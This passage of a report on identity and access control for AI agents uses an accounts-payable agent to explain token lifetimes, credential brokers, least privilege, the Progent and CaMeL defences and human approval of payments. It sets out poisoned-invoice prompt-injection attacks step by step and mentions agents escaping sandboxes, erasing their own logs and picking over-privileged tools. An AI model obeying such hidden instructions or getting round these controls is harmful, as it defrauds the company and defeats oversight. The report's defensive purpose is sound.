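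Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports several risks that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, found in the lifecycle of an agent's credentials. An identity may outlast its agent, and attackers may exploit credentials no longer in use. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its authorisation stays the same. For example, if the supplier gives the accounts-payable agent a browser, the owner should update the registry and reconsider what the agent can reach.

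People forget to update lists, so the registry works better if it also controls the accounts. NIST's concept paper mentions SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets one system create, update and remove identities in others. The company could use SCIM to ensure that no agent gets an account until somebody has entered an owner in the registry. If the registry also received notice of staff departures from the HR system, it could alert a manager when an agent's owner left.

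Agents on employees' own computers are the hardest to include. NIST notes that these agents, which often run on the employee's own login, are difficult to manage centrally and encourage people to keep permanent credentials in local files.

### How long a credential lasts

A key valid for 90 days is usable 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token:

90 × 24 × 60 ÷ 15 = 8,640

Suppose a thief steals one of the agent's 15-minute payment tokens while the $50,000 rolling cap applies. The thief could reach the cap within minutes, but the token would expire before the cap allowed any more payments. With a 90-day key, the thief could take $50,000 every day, or $4.5 million in total if nobody noticed. The key lasts 8,640 times as long as the token, but the possible loss is only 90 times as large because the cap limits how much anyone can take in a day.

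Short lifetimes help less against data theft, since a thief might copy the whole supplier register in 15 minutes. They still limit how long the thief can keep returning for new information. The attacker who stole Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days.

In its August post, NIST is especially critical of permanent API keys, which are fixed codes a program presents when it uses another system. An API key doesn't prove who is using it, and it gives broad access to the system's functions. NIST says a short-lived agent's credentials and permissions should last no longer than the agent does.

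A 15-minute token offers little protection if a thief can find a longer-lasting credential stored with it. Many systems issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get new short-lived tokens without logging in again. Thakker calls a refresh token kept in the same environment "a long-lived secret by another name". A company that asks its supplier how long the agent's tokens last should also ask what the agent uses to renew them.

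The company can make a copied token useless by tying it to the machine or container that requested it. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the agent's software holds a private key and signs a short proof for each request. The receiving system checks that the proof matches the token. A thief who found the token in a log couldn't use it without the private key, though one who controlled the agent's machine might get both the token and the key.

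### A broker that holds the secret

The company can also keep credentials away from the model altogether. A broker, which Thakker calls a proxy, is a separate program that adds the credential to each request on its way out. When the accounts-payable agent pays an invoice, it could work like this:

1. The model decides to pay a supplier $1,000, and the agent's software sends that request to the broker without a payment token.
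2. The broker checks which agent sent the request, perhaps by its SPIFFE certificate.
3. The broker gets a short-lived token for this request, attaches it and sends the request to the payments system.
4. The broker passes the result back to the agent and leaves out the token.

Hidden text in an invoice might tell the model to email its payment token to an outsider, but the model can't do so if a broker holds the token. A broker can also prevent some overreach. If PocketOS had kept its token in a broker that refused deletions, the agent that wiped its database would not have found the token.

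Brokers are also useful for older services that accept only permanent keys. According to Help Net Security's interview, a proxy is the only way to keep such a key out of the agent. But Thakker warns that companies can build the proxy badly in several ways:

- It may add a credential to any request, wherever the request is going. Hidden text could then make the agent contact an outsider's server, and the broker would deliver a token to it. A list of permitted destinations prevents this.
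- It may forward the caller's own token from one system to the next, which gives a thief another place to steal it at each step.
- It may use one credential for every agent, so that their actions look identical in the logs.
- It may keep the secret on the same machine as the agent, where an intruder who takes over the agent could reach it.

A broker also concentrates authority, so an intruder who controls one holding ten agents' credentials can act as all ten. Drift's store of customer tokens carried a similar risk. The broker therefore needs narrow permissions for each agent and at least as much protection as the payments system.

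### Why a hijacked agent keeps its access

Short-lived tokens and brokers help against someone who has copied a credential, but an outsider who has hijacked the agent with a poisoned email can act through the agent without a copy. The agent's software requests a new token every 15 minutes, and the identity system issues it once SPIRE confirms that the software is the accounts-payable program. If this went on for 90 days, the agent would receive 8,640 tokens, and the hijacker would have access through it for as long as a thief with the 90-day key.

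Tying tokens to a machine does not stop the outsider, because the requests come from the right machine. The broker adds a credential to the payment request whether the money is going to the outsider or to a genuine supplier. Delegation limits the agent to what the person it acts for is allowed to do, but Maria is allowed to make payments, so the outsider could still get money.

Short token lifetimes become useful again once somebody notices the problem, because the identity system can then refuse to issue the next token. The agent loses access within 15 minutes, even to systems that don't check whether a token has been cancelled. Until then, the loss depends on what the agent's permissions allow and whether a person has to approve its payments.

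### NIST's identity project

NIST is trying to turn these methods into instructions companies can follow. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) accepted comments on the February 2026 concept paper until 2 April. The paper proposed applying existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, to agents inside companies. The project would link each agent to the people it works for, record its actions under its own identity, and track where its instructions and data came from.

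The proposal leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. It would therefore help the example company manage its own agent, but not decide whether to trust an agent that emails on a supplier's behalf. The paper also raised the problem of how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, which is harder than choosing a login method.

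Since the paper drew its more than 600 responses, NIST has taken several further steps:

- The August post argued that companies should build on the identity standards they already have.
- On 15 September NIST finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, having earlier pointed companies that deploy agents to draft guidance on managing tokens.
- On 27 October NIST published its ten design principles in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update reports that they make each agent traceable to whoever launched it, and keep what it may do separate from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together, including delegation and least privilege.
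- By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments on a new online hub and was taking feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

NIST still plans to demonstrate these methods and publish a practice guide with example systems its laboratory has built from commercial products. Companies can already use the standards and principles, but they have no complete NIST design to copy.

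### Whether agents need a new class of account

In 2025 Clinton called for a new class of account for virtual employees. Otsuka and colleagues go further, concluding that designers cannot adapt human identity systems to agents and have to start from first principles. Unlike a person, who has one body, legal standing and a continuous life, an agent has no legal standing, can run as many copies at once, and can have its instructions changed between logging in and acting.

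Ramil and colleagues propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent behaves, a cryptographic key and a link to a responsible person. Biometric Update reports that Kantara had intended to extend its existing digital identity framework to agents, but found their problems different enough to need a separate framework.

NIST's August post starts from the opposite position, that many uses of agents fit the ways people already delegate access to software, and that today's standards are the foundation for future ones. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises responses to a different NIST request about agent security, found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several respondents wanted agents to have their own unique credentials.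 In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID likewise told NIST that its experience with identity systems could be adapted to agents. Vendors such as SpruceID gain if companies extend the kind of product these vendors already sell.

Some readers disputed NIST's argument in comments under the post. One objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This is true, but it applies to human employees too, since Maria's login doesn't prove that she will pay the right supplier. The objection supports spending limits and monitoring more than a new kind of account.

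The fingerprints that Ramil and colleagues propose could reveal problems that SPIFFE can't, such as a supplier secretly replacing the model. They would probably be less useful against a poisoned invoice, because one $1,000 payment to the wrong account looks much like the day's other 39 payments. Ramil and colleagues also designed their system for open networks with no trusted intermediary, whereas an employer runs its own identity system and decides which agents to admit.

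Adding a separate account type for agents to existing systems is a more modest change and easier to justify. Microsoft's logs can list an agent's user account as an ordinary user, so administrators have to check other records to tell which users are agents. If every log marked the new accounts as agents', this step would be unnecessary. The account type could also have its own rules, such as requiring an owner and forbidding passwords. This is compatible with NIST's position that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials while continuing to use OAuth and SPIFFE.

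The case for new identity systems is strongest when agents pass work to one another. Otsuka and colleagues classify SPIFFE as ready for use and OAuth as partly adequate, which is less severe than their claim that existing identity systems have "collapsed". They say that OAuth handles a single handover well. Maria's request to the accounts-payable agent is a single handover. If that agent passed the payment to a second agent, which used a third, the payments system would need proof of every handover and proof that no agent had gained permissions along the way. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain.

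Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still. Hushmesh, a company working on its own alternative, argued in a comment on NIST's post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its staff, key management and policies. If a supplier's agent asked the accounts-payable agent for money, a valid credential might show which company the request came from, but the example company would still have to trust that the supplier had kept its keys safe.

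## Setting permissions and keeping them from growing

After the payments system verifies that a request comes from the accounts-payable agent, it still has to check whether the agent is allowed to make that request. Under least privilege, the system should carry out the request only if the agent's task needs it. It is hard to judge in advance which actions a task will need, because the agent chooses its own steps.

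### Why least privilege is hard for an agent

An agent often finds out what access it needs partway through a task. Most invoices quote an order number, so the accounts-payable agent only has to look up that order. If the number is missing, it may have to search old emails or the supplier's past orders. Allowing those searches for every invoice gives the agent more access than it usually needs, but forbidding them leaves some invoices unpaid. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November, Zhou and Zhang (2026) suggest giving the agent limited access to explore first. It can then form a plan and ask separately for any further access the plan requires.

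Two ways of doing the same task may also need different access rights. To pay an invoice, the accounts-payable agent could read the supplier's bank details in the register and type the account number into a payment request. It could also send the payments system an order number and let that system look up the account, without the agent seeing the bank details. Even if the company grants only the rights the first method needs, the agent has more access than the task requires.

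Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to consider permissions while they are choosing a plan. If π is a plan that would do the job well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions it needs and G is the set the agent already has, the agent should look for a plan where

A(π) ⊆ G

An agent should first look for a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. The choice between plans isn't always clear, because one may read sensitive files inside the company while another sends less sensitive ones to an outside service. Somebody has to decide which is worse for the company.

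Agents don't reliably choose tools that need less access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many leading models picked powerful tools when weaker ones would have done the job, or switched to them after a temporary failure. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested labelling each tool with its level of privilege, using eight models and 544 simulated scenarios. The labels cut the choice of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, they mainly delayed the switch to more powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked best, raising the share of scenarios that one model completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Despite this large improvement, a company should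 still remove any tool it doesn't want its agent to use.

### Permissions by role, by task and by action

A permission that comes with an agent's role applies to every task the agent does. An accounts-payable agent, for example, might be allowed to read any order and pay any supplier. The list of role permissions is short and easy to audit, but it has to cover even the most unusual invoice, so it is broader than the other invoices require.

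The company can instead set permissions for each task. When the agent starts on an invoice for order 7315, it could receive the right to read that order and pay that supplier, and lose both when it finishes. Writing separate permissions by hand for 40 invoices a day would take too long, so software has to produce them. An ordinary program can do this when the work follows a pattern. For more varied work, several research designs use a language model, which can get the permissions wrong.

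A check at each action can use facts that change during the task, such as a dispute that the purchasing team opened an hour ago or the amount left under the $50,000 cap. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends verifying an agent's identity and authorisation at a central decision point for every request. The check depends on the facts available to it, so a payments system with no record of disputes will pay a disputed invoice however often it checks the agent's rights.

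A company can combine these methods, using the role's permissions as the upper limit. If the task permissions and action checks can only remove rights, a mistake in them can't give the agent more access than its role allows.

The text an agent reads can supply facts for these checks, but it shouldn't add permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that is allowed to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, while a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The assistant can use the directory to identify the recipient its user has already approved, but the document can't authorise another. Likewise, the accounts-payable agent can use an invoice to identify the order it concerns, but not to determine which bank accounts the agent may pay.

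### Why an agent acting for a person gets only the overlap

When the agent acts for Maria, it should be able to do only what both of them may do:

rights for this request = Maria's rights ∩ the agent's rights

If the payments system checked only the agent's rights, anyone able to message the agent could get it to do things they have no right to do themselves, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If the system checked only Maria's rights, the agent could do everything she can. If she can add suppliers to the register, for example, an attacker could hide text in an email that makes the agent add a false one. Checking both sets of rights prevents this because the agent has no right to add suppliers, even for Maria, though she can still add them herself.

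In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) require this double check on every action. They also attach conditions to a delegation, such as letting an agent read an employee's mailbox only inside the company network. Each time one agent passes work to another, it has to pass on fewer rights than it holds. The accounts-payable agent could let a second agent look up orders for it, but shouldn't pass on the right to pay.

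Narrowing agents' rights each time they delegate doesn't limit what they can do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each of which may buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. Copies of the accounts-payable agent could also exceed a shared cap. Suppose they have already paid out $48,000 of the $50,000, and two copies check the balance at the same moment. Each finds $2,000 left and pays $2,000, so the total reaches $52,000. To prevent this, the payments system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step.

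When an agent processes invoices on its own, no user's permissions further limit what it can access, so the agent's permissions have to be tight enough by themselves.

### A permission table for the accounts-payable agent

The table below is for an agent that may pay up to $5,000 without a clerk. The agent uses the safer payment route, supplying an order number and an amount. The payments system then looks up the supplier on the order and the supplier's bank account in the register.

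| System | What the agent may do | Limits | What the system must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the invoices folder and reply to suppliers | Replies only to addresses in the supplier register, without attachments, at most 20 a day | Reading other folders, forwarding or deleting email, writing to anyone else |
| Purchase-order system | Look up an order and its status | One order at a time, at most 100 a day | Creating, approving or changing orders; exporting lists |
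| Supplier register | Look up a supplier's name and email address | One supplier at a time, at most 100 a day | Showing bank details, adding suppliers, changing records |
| Payments system | Pay an invoice for an approved order that isn't in dispute | $5,000 a payment, $50,000 in any 24 hours, and never more in total than the value of the order | Accepting an account number from the agent, changing the limits, altering payment records |

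Each system should refuse anything that the table doesn't allow, including the actions in the last column. Listing these actions explicitly protects the company if somebody later gives the agent a broad permission that happens to include one of them, provided that the systems apply refusals before permissions. It also gives testers a list of actions to try.

Written limits work only if a system enforces them. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service accepts a message to anybody. The agent's payment token doesn't specify an amount either, so the payments system, or a program in front of it, has to check each request against the limits.

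Failed requests need a rule too. If a payment request times out, the money may already have been sent, and a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, banks and shops often give each request an identifier and ignore repeats. An agent might accidentally get around this check by responding to the timeout with two payments of $2,000 instead of one of $4,000, which would look like new requests. The limit on the total for each order would catch this if the payments system also counts requests whose outcome is still unknown.

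### What the table stops in a poisoned-invoice attack

Suppose an outsider sends the agent an invoice that quotes a genuine order number and contains hidden instructions. The permissions would affect the attack as follows:

1. The agent reads the email. The mailbox allows this, because reading invoices is the agent's job.
2. The agent looks up the order. The purchase-order system allows this for the same reason.
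3. The hidden text tells the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The register refuses.
4. The hidden text tells the agent to pay a new account. The payments system refuses to take an account number from the agent.
5. The hidden text tells the agent to email the supplier's order history to the outsider. The mailbox refuses, unless the outsider has taken over the email account of a supplier in the register.
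6. The agent pays the genuine supplier. The payment goes through, even if the supplier never sent the invoice or hasn't delivered the goods.

The outsider can't collect money this way, but a dishonest supplier could bill for an approved order before delivering anything and receive up to $5,000 at a time. The company could prevent this by requiring a delivery record before payment. The register also becomes a more attractive target, because if a clerk believes a false email and changes a supplier's bank details, the agent will send payments to the new account without breaking any rule.

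Permissions also can't ensure that the agent does its job. Hidden text might cause it to ignore a rival supplier's invoices, and ignoring them requires no access.

### Dangerous combinations

The "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which together could let an outsider steal data through an agent. If the agent can't send anything out, text hidden in a stranger's email may spoil its work but can't make it leak data. If it has no private data, an outsider might use it to send spam but wouldn't learn any secrets. If it never reads untrusted text, an outsider has no easy way to instruct it, although it could still leak something by mistake.

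A company that assesses permissions one at a time can approve a dangerous combination. If an accounts-payable agent that already reads strangers' emails and can reply to anyone is also allowed to read staff expense claims, an outsider could email the agent and get it to send those claims out. Assessed alone, the new permission might look harmless because the agent can't change the claims.

Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven scales, including how trustworthy their inputs are, how sensitive their data are and what actions they can take. The accounts-payable agent is at the riskiest level for inputs, because anyone can email it, and for actions, because it can make changes in other systems. Changing either would stop the agent from doing much of its job, so it is easier for the company to limit the agent's access to sensitive data. The permission table does this by keeping bank details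 away from the agent.

Some ways of sending data out are easy to miss. An agent that can only read web pages can still leak data, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. A payment may also have a free-text reference that appears on the recipient's bank statement. The payments system should fill in that reference itself, perhaps with the order number.

The combination can also arise across several agents. One agent might read outside emails and pass summaries to a second, which has access to personnel files and can send messages. Text hidden in an email may survive in the summary and reach the second agent, even though that agent never reads an email. The company therefore has to assess the two agents together, because neither looks dangerous by itself.

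### Progent: checking each tool call

An agent affects other systems through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "pay order 7315, amount $1,000". Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. In simplified form, the rules for one invoice might look like this:

```text
forbid make_payment  when amount > 5000
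allow  get_order     when order == "7315"
allow  make_payment  when order == "7315" and amount <= 1000
```

Progent works in the following steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes the initial rules. It hasn't yet read any outside text, so an attacker can't influence it.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message and can carry on with the rest of its task.
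3. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose different rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that can prove logical statements, compares the two sets of rules. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise they need approval.

The rule-writing model can make mistakes, but it can't add permissions without approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

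Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office software, where attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. To simulate a careless user, they approved every request for more permissions. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

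The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules based on the user's request. Only 6% of later changes would have needed approval. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, partly because Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address.

Progent's evaluation also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because booking a hotel is within the agent's task. It also doesn't deal with attacks that only change what the agent writes.

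Progent's guarantee might not protect a company from a fraudulent invoice. Suppose a manager tells the agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's email, and the payments system accepts account numbers. The model sets the initial rules before it has read the email, so it can't specify the right account and may allow payments to any account. After the agent reads the email, the model might limit payments to the account listed there. The solver would accept this change automatically because it only removes permissions, even if the account belongs to someone other than the supplier.

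The company can prevent this by writing its own rule. Progent supports fixed rules that override whatever the model writes, and one of these could restrict payments to accounts in the supplier register.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that records where each piece of data came from. It uses two language models. A privileged model plans the task from the user's request and never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't use tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a Python program. For an invoice, the plan might look like this:

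```python
email   = find_email(sender="Acme", subject="invoice")
order   = extract(email, "order number")
amount  = extract(email, "amount due")
account = account_from_register(order)
pay(account, amount)
```

The quarantined model carries out the two "extract" steps. Hidden text in the email can make the model return a wrong order number or amount, but can't add a step to the program.

An attacker might still do harm by supplying a wrong value, so CaMeL also checks the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter that runs the program tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the values and their tags. In the invoice example, the company could refuse any payment whose account number came from an email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of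 what these checks can stop.

The policies are hard to get right. The account in this example came from the register, but the program found it using an order number from the email. A policy that rejected anything influenced by an email would block every invoice, but one that ignored that influence would let an outsider choose which of the company's suppliers gets paid.

An agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two counted as successful in the original tests. One was a scoring error, in which the benchmark counted a quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack. In the other, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed.

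That second case closely resembles the poisoned invoice. CaMeL's designers considered it out of scope, and *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems have had the same kind of failure. If a user wants the agent to pay whatever account a document specifies, tracing the account number to that document doesn't show that the number is wrong. The company needs to check it against another source, such as the supplier register.

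### What later tests and designs add

In 2026 reruns of CaMeL, task completion fell by more than the seven percentage points originally reported. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack when its policies were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Separating the two models therefore wasn't enough. Most of the protection in that test came from the policies, which also stopped the agent from finishing its work.

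*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences against newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases for each defence. The gap between CaMeL and the filter may therefore be only two attacks, but the difference in completed tasks is too large to attribute to the small sample.

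*AutoDojo* (2026) also reports several results for CaMeL and a related design called DRIFT in which fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only about 26% to 60% of ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this loss of performance will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Newer designs try to keep the protection while losing less work, or extend it to other kinds of agent:

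- *ToolFence* (2026) deals directly with the invoice problem, in which the agent uses a permitted tool but an attacker has changed an important value. It specifies where each sensitive value may come from and sets a budget for each task. It reports almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo and much less delay than CaMeL.
- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents. Zhou and Zhang explain that it sends trusted instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so that the data can't become part of another agent's instructions.
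- *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs, including checks on the order of its steps.
- *CapLite* (2026) is for small models, which may be poor at writing security rules, so it doesn't ask them to write any.
- *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks risky data as it moves between agents. When attackers disguised their data or split an attack across several agents, 20.9% to 24.5% of attacks still succeeded.

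SafeFlow's result shows how much a defence's success depends on the attacker. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks designed around eight defences succeeded more than half the time. Shi and colleagues tested Progent against three attacks of this kind and found that only slightly more attacks succeeded. But they chose the attacks themselves, and an outsider might find better ones.

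*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted instructions have replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, so it makes every defence look worse at getting work done. AgentDojo can also count an attack as successful even though it was blocked. Shi and colleagues corrected one such task by hand, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a separate score that treats an attack as a failure if the policy denied all the harmful tool calls it could identify.

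The accounts-payable agent does much the same thing 40 times a day, so the company can write its rules by hand. A payments system that looks up the account in the register protects against a false account number without a second language model or data tracking. Progent and CaMeL are more useful for an assistant whose tasks vary too much to write rules in advance. The evidence favours Progent's approach if the assistant has to finish most of its work, and CaMeL's if a leak would be much worse than an unfinished task.

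### Network limits and sandboxes

A tool check covers only the calls that pass through it. Shi and colleagues note that a version of Progent that needs no changes to the agent's software can't control the agent's built-in tools. If such an agent can run its own code, it might contact an outside server without making a call that Progent can check. A sandbox adds a second boundary by limiting which files, programs and network addresses the agent's software can reach.

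The NCSC's August advice is to block all network connections by default where possible and allow only the necessary ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The accounts-payable agent needs to connect only to its four systems, the identity system and the service that runs its model. If hidden text led it to try uploading a file to any other address, the connection would fail.

A list of permitted addresses doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service on the list. If the mail service is permitted, the agent can still email data to an outsider. The NCSC therefore also suggests proxies designed for the specific service they protect. Such a proxy could let the agent read messages and reply to registered suppliers, and block everything else.

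Sandboxes can fail too. The NCSC warns that agents may find configuration mistakes or vulnerabilities in them, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. It recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and its model in separate places where possible, so an agent that escapes from one doesn't immediately reach the others. The five-country guidance adds that agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs, because they might erase evidence of what they did.

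None of this prevents a bad payment through the proper channel. The payments system is on the list of permitted addresses, so the sandbox will let the agent contact it whether the invoice is genuine or fake. The limits in the permission table are still needed to stop such payments.

### How permissions grow

Scope creep usually happens through a series of changes that each seem reasonable. Suppose the accounts-payable agent starts the year with the permissions in the table:

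- In March its supplier adds a web browser so that it can track deliveries. The agent can now read untrusted web pages, and has a new way to send data out.
- In June an administrator adds it to the finance team's user group, because it needs one shared folder. The group can also read payroll files, so the agent inherits access to those.
- In September a manager raises its daily cap to $100,000 to clear a backlog, and nobody lowers it again. The most it could lose in a day has doubled.
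- In November the company introduces a purchasing agent that approves orders. The accounts-payable agent pays those orders without any change to its own permissions.

By December, hidden text on a web page could make the agent send out payroll data, although nobody had decided to give it that combination of permissions.

A review of the accounts-payable agent's rights alone would miss a risk that comes from the purchasing agent. The five-country guidance warns that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who takes over the trusted agent can affect both. If the purchasing agent can also add suppliers to the register, an attacker who controlled it could add a false supplier and approve an order from that supplier. The accounts-payable agent would then pay without exceeding any of its limits. The company should therefore keep the power to add suppliers separate from the power to approve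 orders, as it probably would with human staff.

Old approvals cause similar problems. In the agencies' customer-support scenario, the attacker benefited because the system checked permissions only at start-up. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delayed action can run after its approval is no longer valid. If the accounts-payable agent queues a payment on Friday and the purchasing team disputes the order over the weekend, the payments system should check again on Monday before it sends the money.

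A tool can also change without anyone granting a new permission. Its supplier might update it to forward data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would describe everything a tool can read, send or change, so that a company could compare each new version with what it had approved. Keeping these descriptions accurate is an open problem, especially for services whose code a customer can't inspect. For now, a company can follow the agencies' advice to allow only approved versions of each tool.

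Some permission growth is preventable. The agencies say agents should never be able to change their own privileges, and every delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. If the manager's September increase had expired after two weeks, nobody would have had to remember to reverse it.

### Comparing rights granted with rights used

An access review can find permission growth that these rules miss. The reviewer exports the agent's current rights, including those it gets through groups, from each system, because the registry only records what somebody intended to grant. The reviewer then counts how often the agent used each right over a fixed period, and compares the rights and the usage counts with the permission table.

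In 12 weeks the accounts-payable agent would handle about 2,400 invoices. A review in December might produce these results:

| Right | How the agent got it | Use in 12 weeks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay approved orders | Permission table | 2,350 payments | Keep |
| Daily cap of $100,000 | Temporary increase in September | Highest daily total was $46,000 | Restore the $50,000 cap |
| Browse the web | Update from the supplier | 12 pages | Remove, and let a clerk check deliveries |
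| Read payroll files | Finance team's group | None | Remove the agent from the group and share the one folder with it |
| Change bank details | Not granted | 3 refused attempts | Find the emails that prompted them |

Unused rights are usually the easiest to remove, but 12 weeks may not include a task that comes up once a year. The owner can remove such a right and grant it again for the few days the agent needs it. Frequent use is weak evidence that the agent needs a right, because agents sometimes choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The reviewer should check a few examples to see whether the agent could have done the same work with less access.

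The review should also list every other agent whose output the agent under review acts on, since that trust won't appear in an export of permissions. The five-country guidance recommends regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. It also advises companies to log privilege changes and have outsiders review their most privileged systems.

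A well-behaved agent may never attempt the actions that the permission table refuses, so logs of its ordinary work can't show whether those refusals work. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover the unauthorised actions that remain possible as well as those that occurred. A tester can check for them by using the agent's account on a copy of the four systems to request a payment of $5,001, look up a supplier's bank details and email an unregistered address. Each request should fail. The tester should repeat these tests whenever the agent gets a new tool, joins a group or starts to rely on another agent, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

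## Requiring approval for consequential actions

The permission table divides the accounts-payable agent's requests into those a system carries out and those it refuses. Some requests fit neither group. The company wants to pay its new suppliers, for example, but may not want the agent to make the first payment to each one unsupervised. The system can hold such a request until a person approves it.

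### Which actions should wait

A company can decide which actions need approval by their impact, reversibility and novelty. Impact is the harm a wrong action would do, including to outsiders. Reversibility is whether the company could undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email it has sent to an outsider. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework calls for human approval especially before irreversible actions, such as payments. Novelty is how far the action differs from those the agent has already done well. Even 800 correct payments to familiar suppliers are little evidence of how it will handle a payment to an unfamiliar one.

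An agent can take a consequential action even when its task looks trivial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful because an administrator can withdraw access from the wrong person but can't retrieve what that person has copied.

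The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to misjudge the risk too. If it thinks "clear this week's invoices" covers disputed ones, it has no reason to ask about them. Hidden text in an email could also tell it that a manager has already agreed. The payments system therefore has to enforce the approval rules, so that the agent can ask for approval more often than they require but not less often.

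### Six approvals a day instead of 40

If a clerk needs two minutes to check a payment, reviewing all 40 daily payments would take 80 minutes. The company could instead review only payments to new suppliers, payments to accounts that have recently changed, and payments over $2,000. If six payments a day meet these criteria, the reviews would take 12 minutes. The clerk could use some of the time saved to phone suppliers about new bank details.

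The other 34 payments go out without review, as would payment of a false $1,500 invoice from a registered supplier with an approved order. Anyone who knows the $2,000 threshold can also stay below it. A dishonest supplier with a $9,000 order could send five invoices for $1,800 each. The total doesn't exceed the value of the order, so the permission table wouldn't stop them either.

A cumulative limit can catch this. The payments system adds each new payment, *x*, to *S*, the amount the supplier has received in the past 30 days, and holds the payment if the total exceeds a limit, *L*:

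*x* + *S* > *L*

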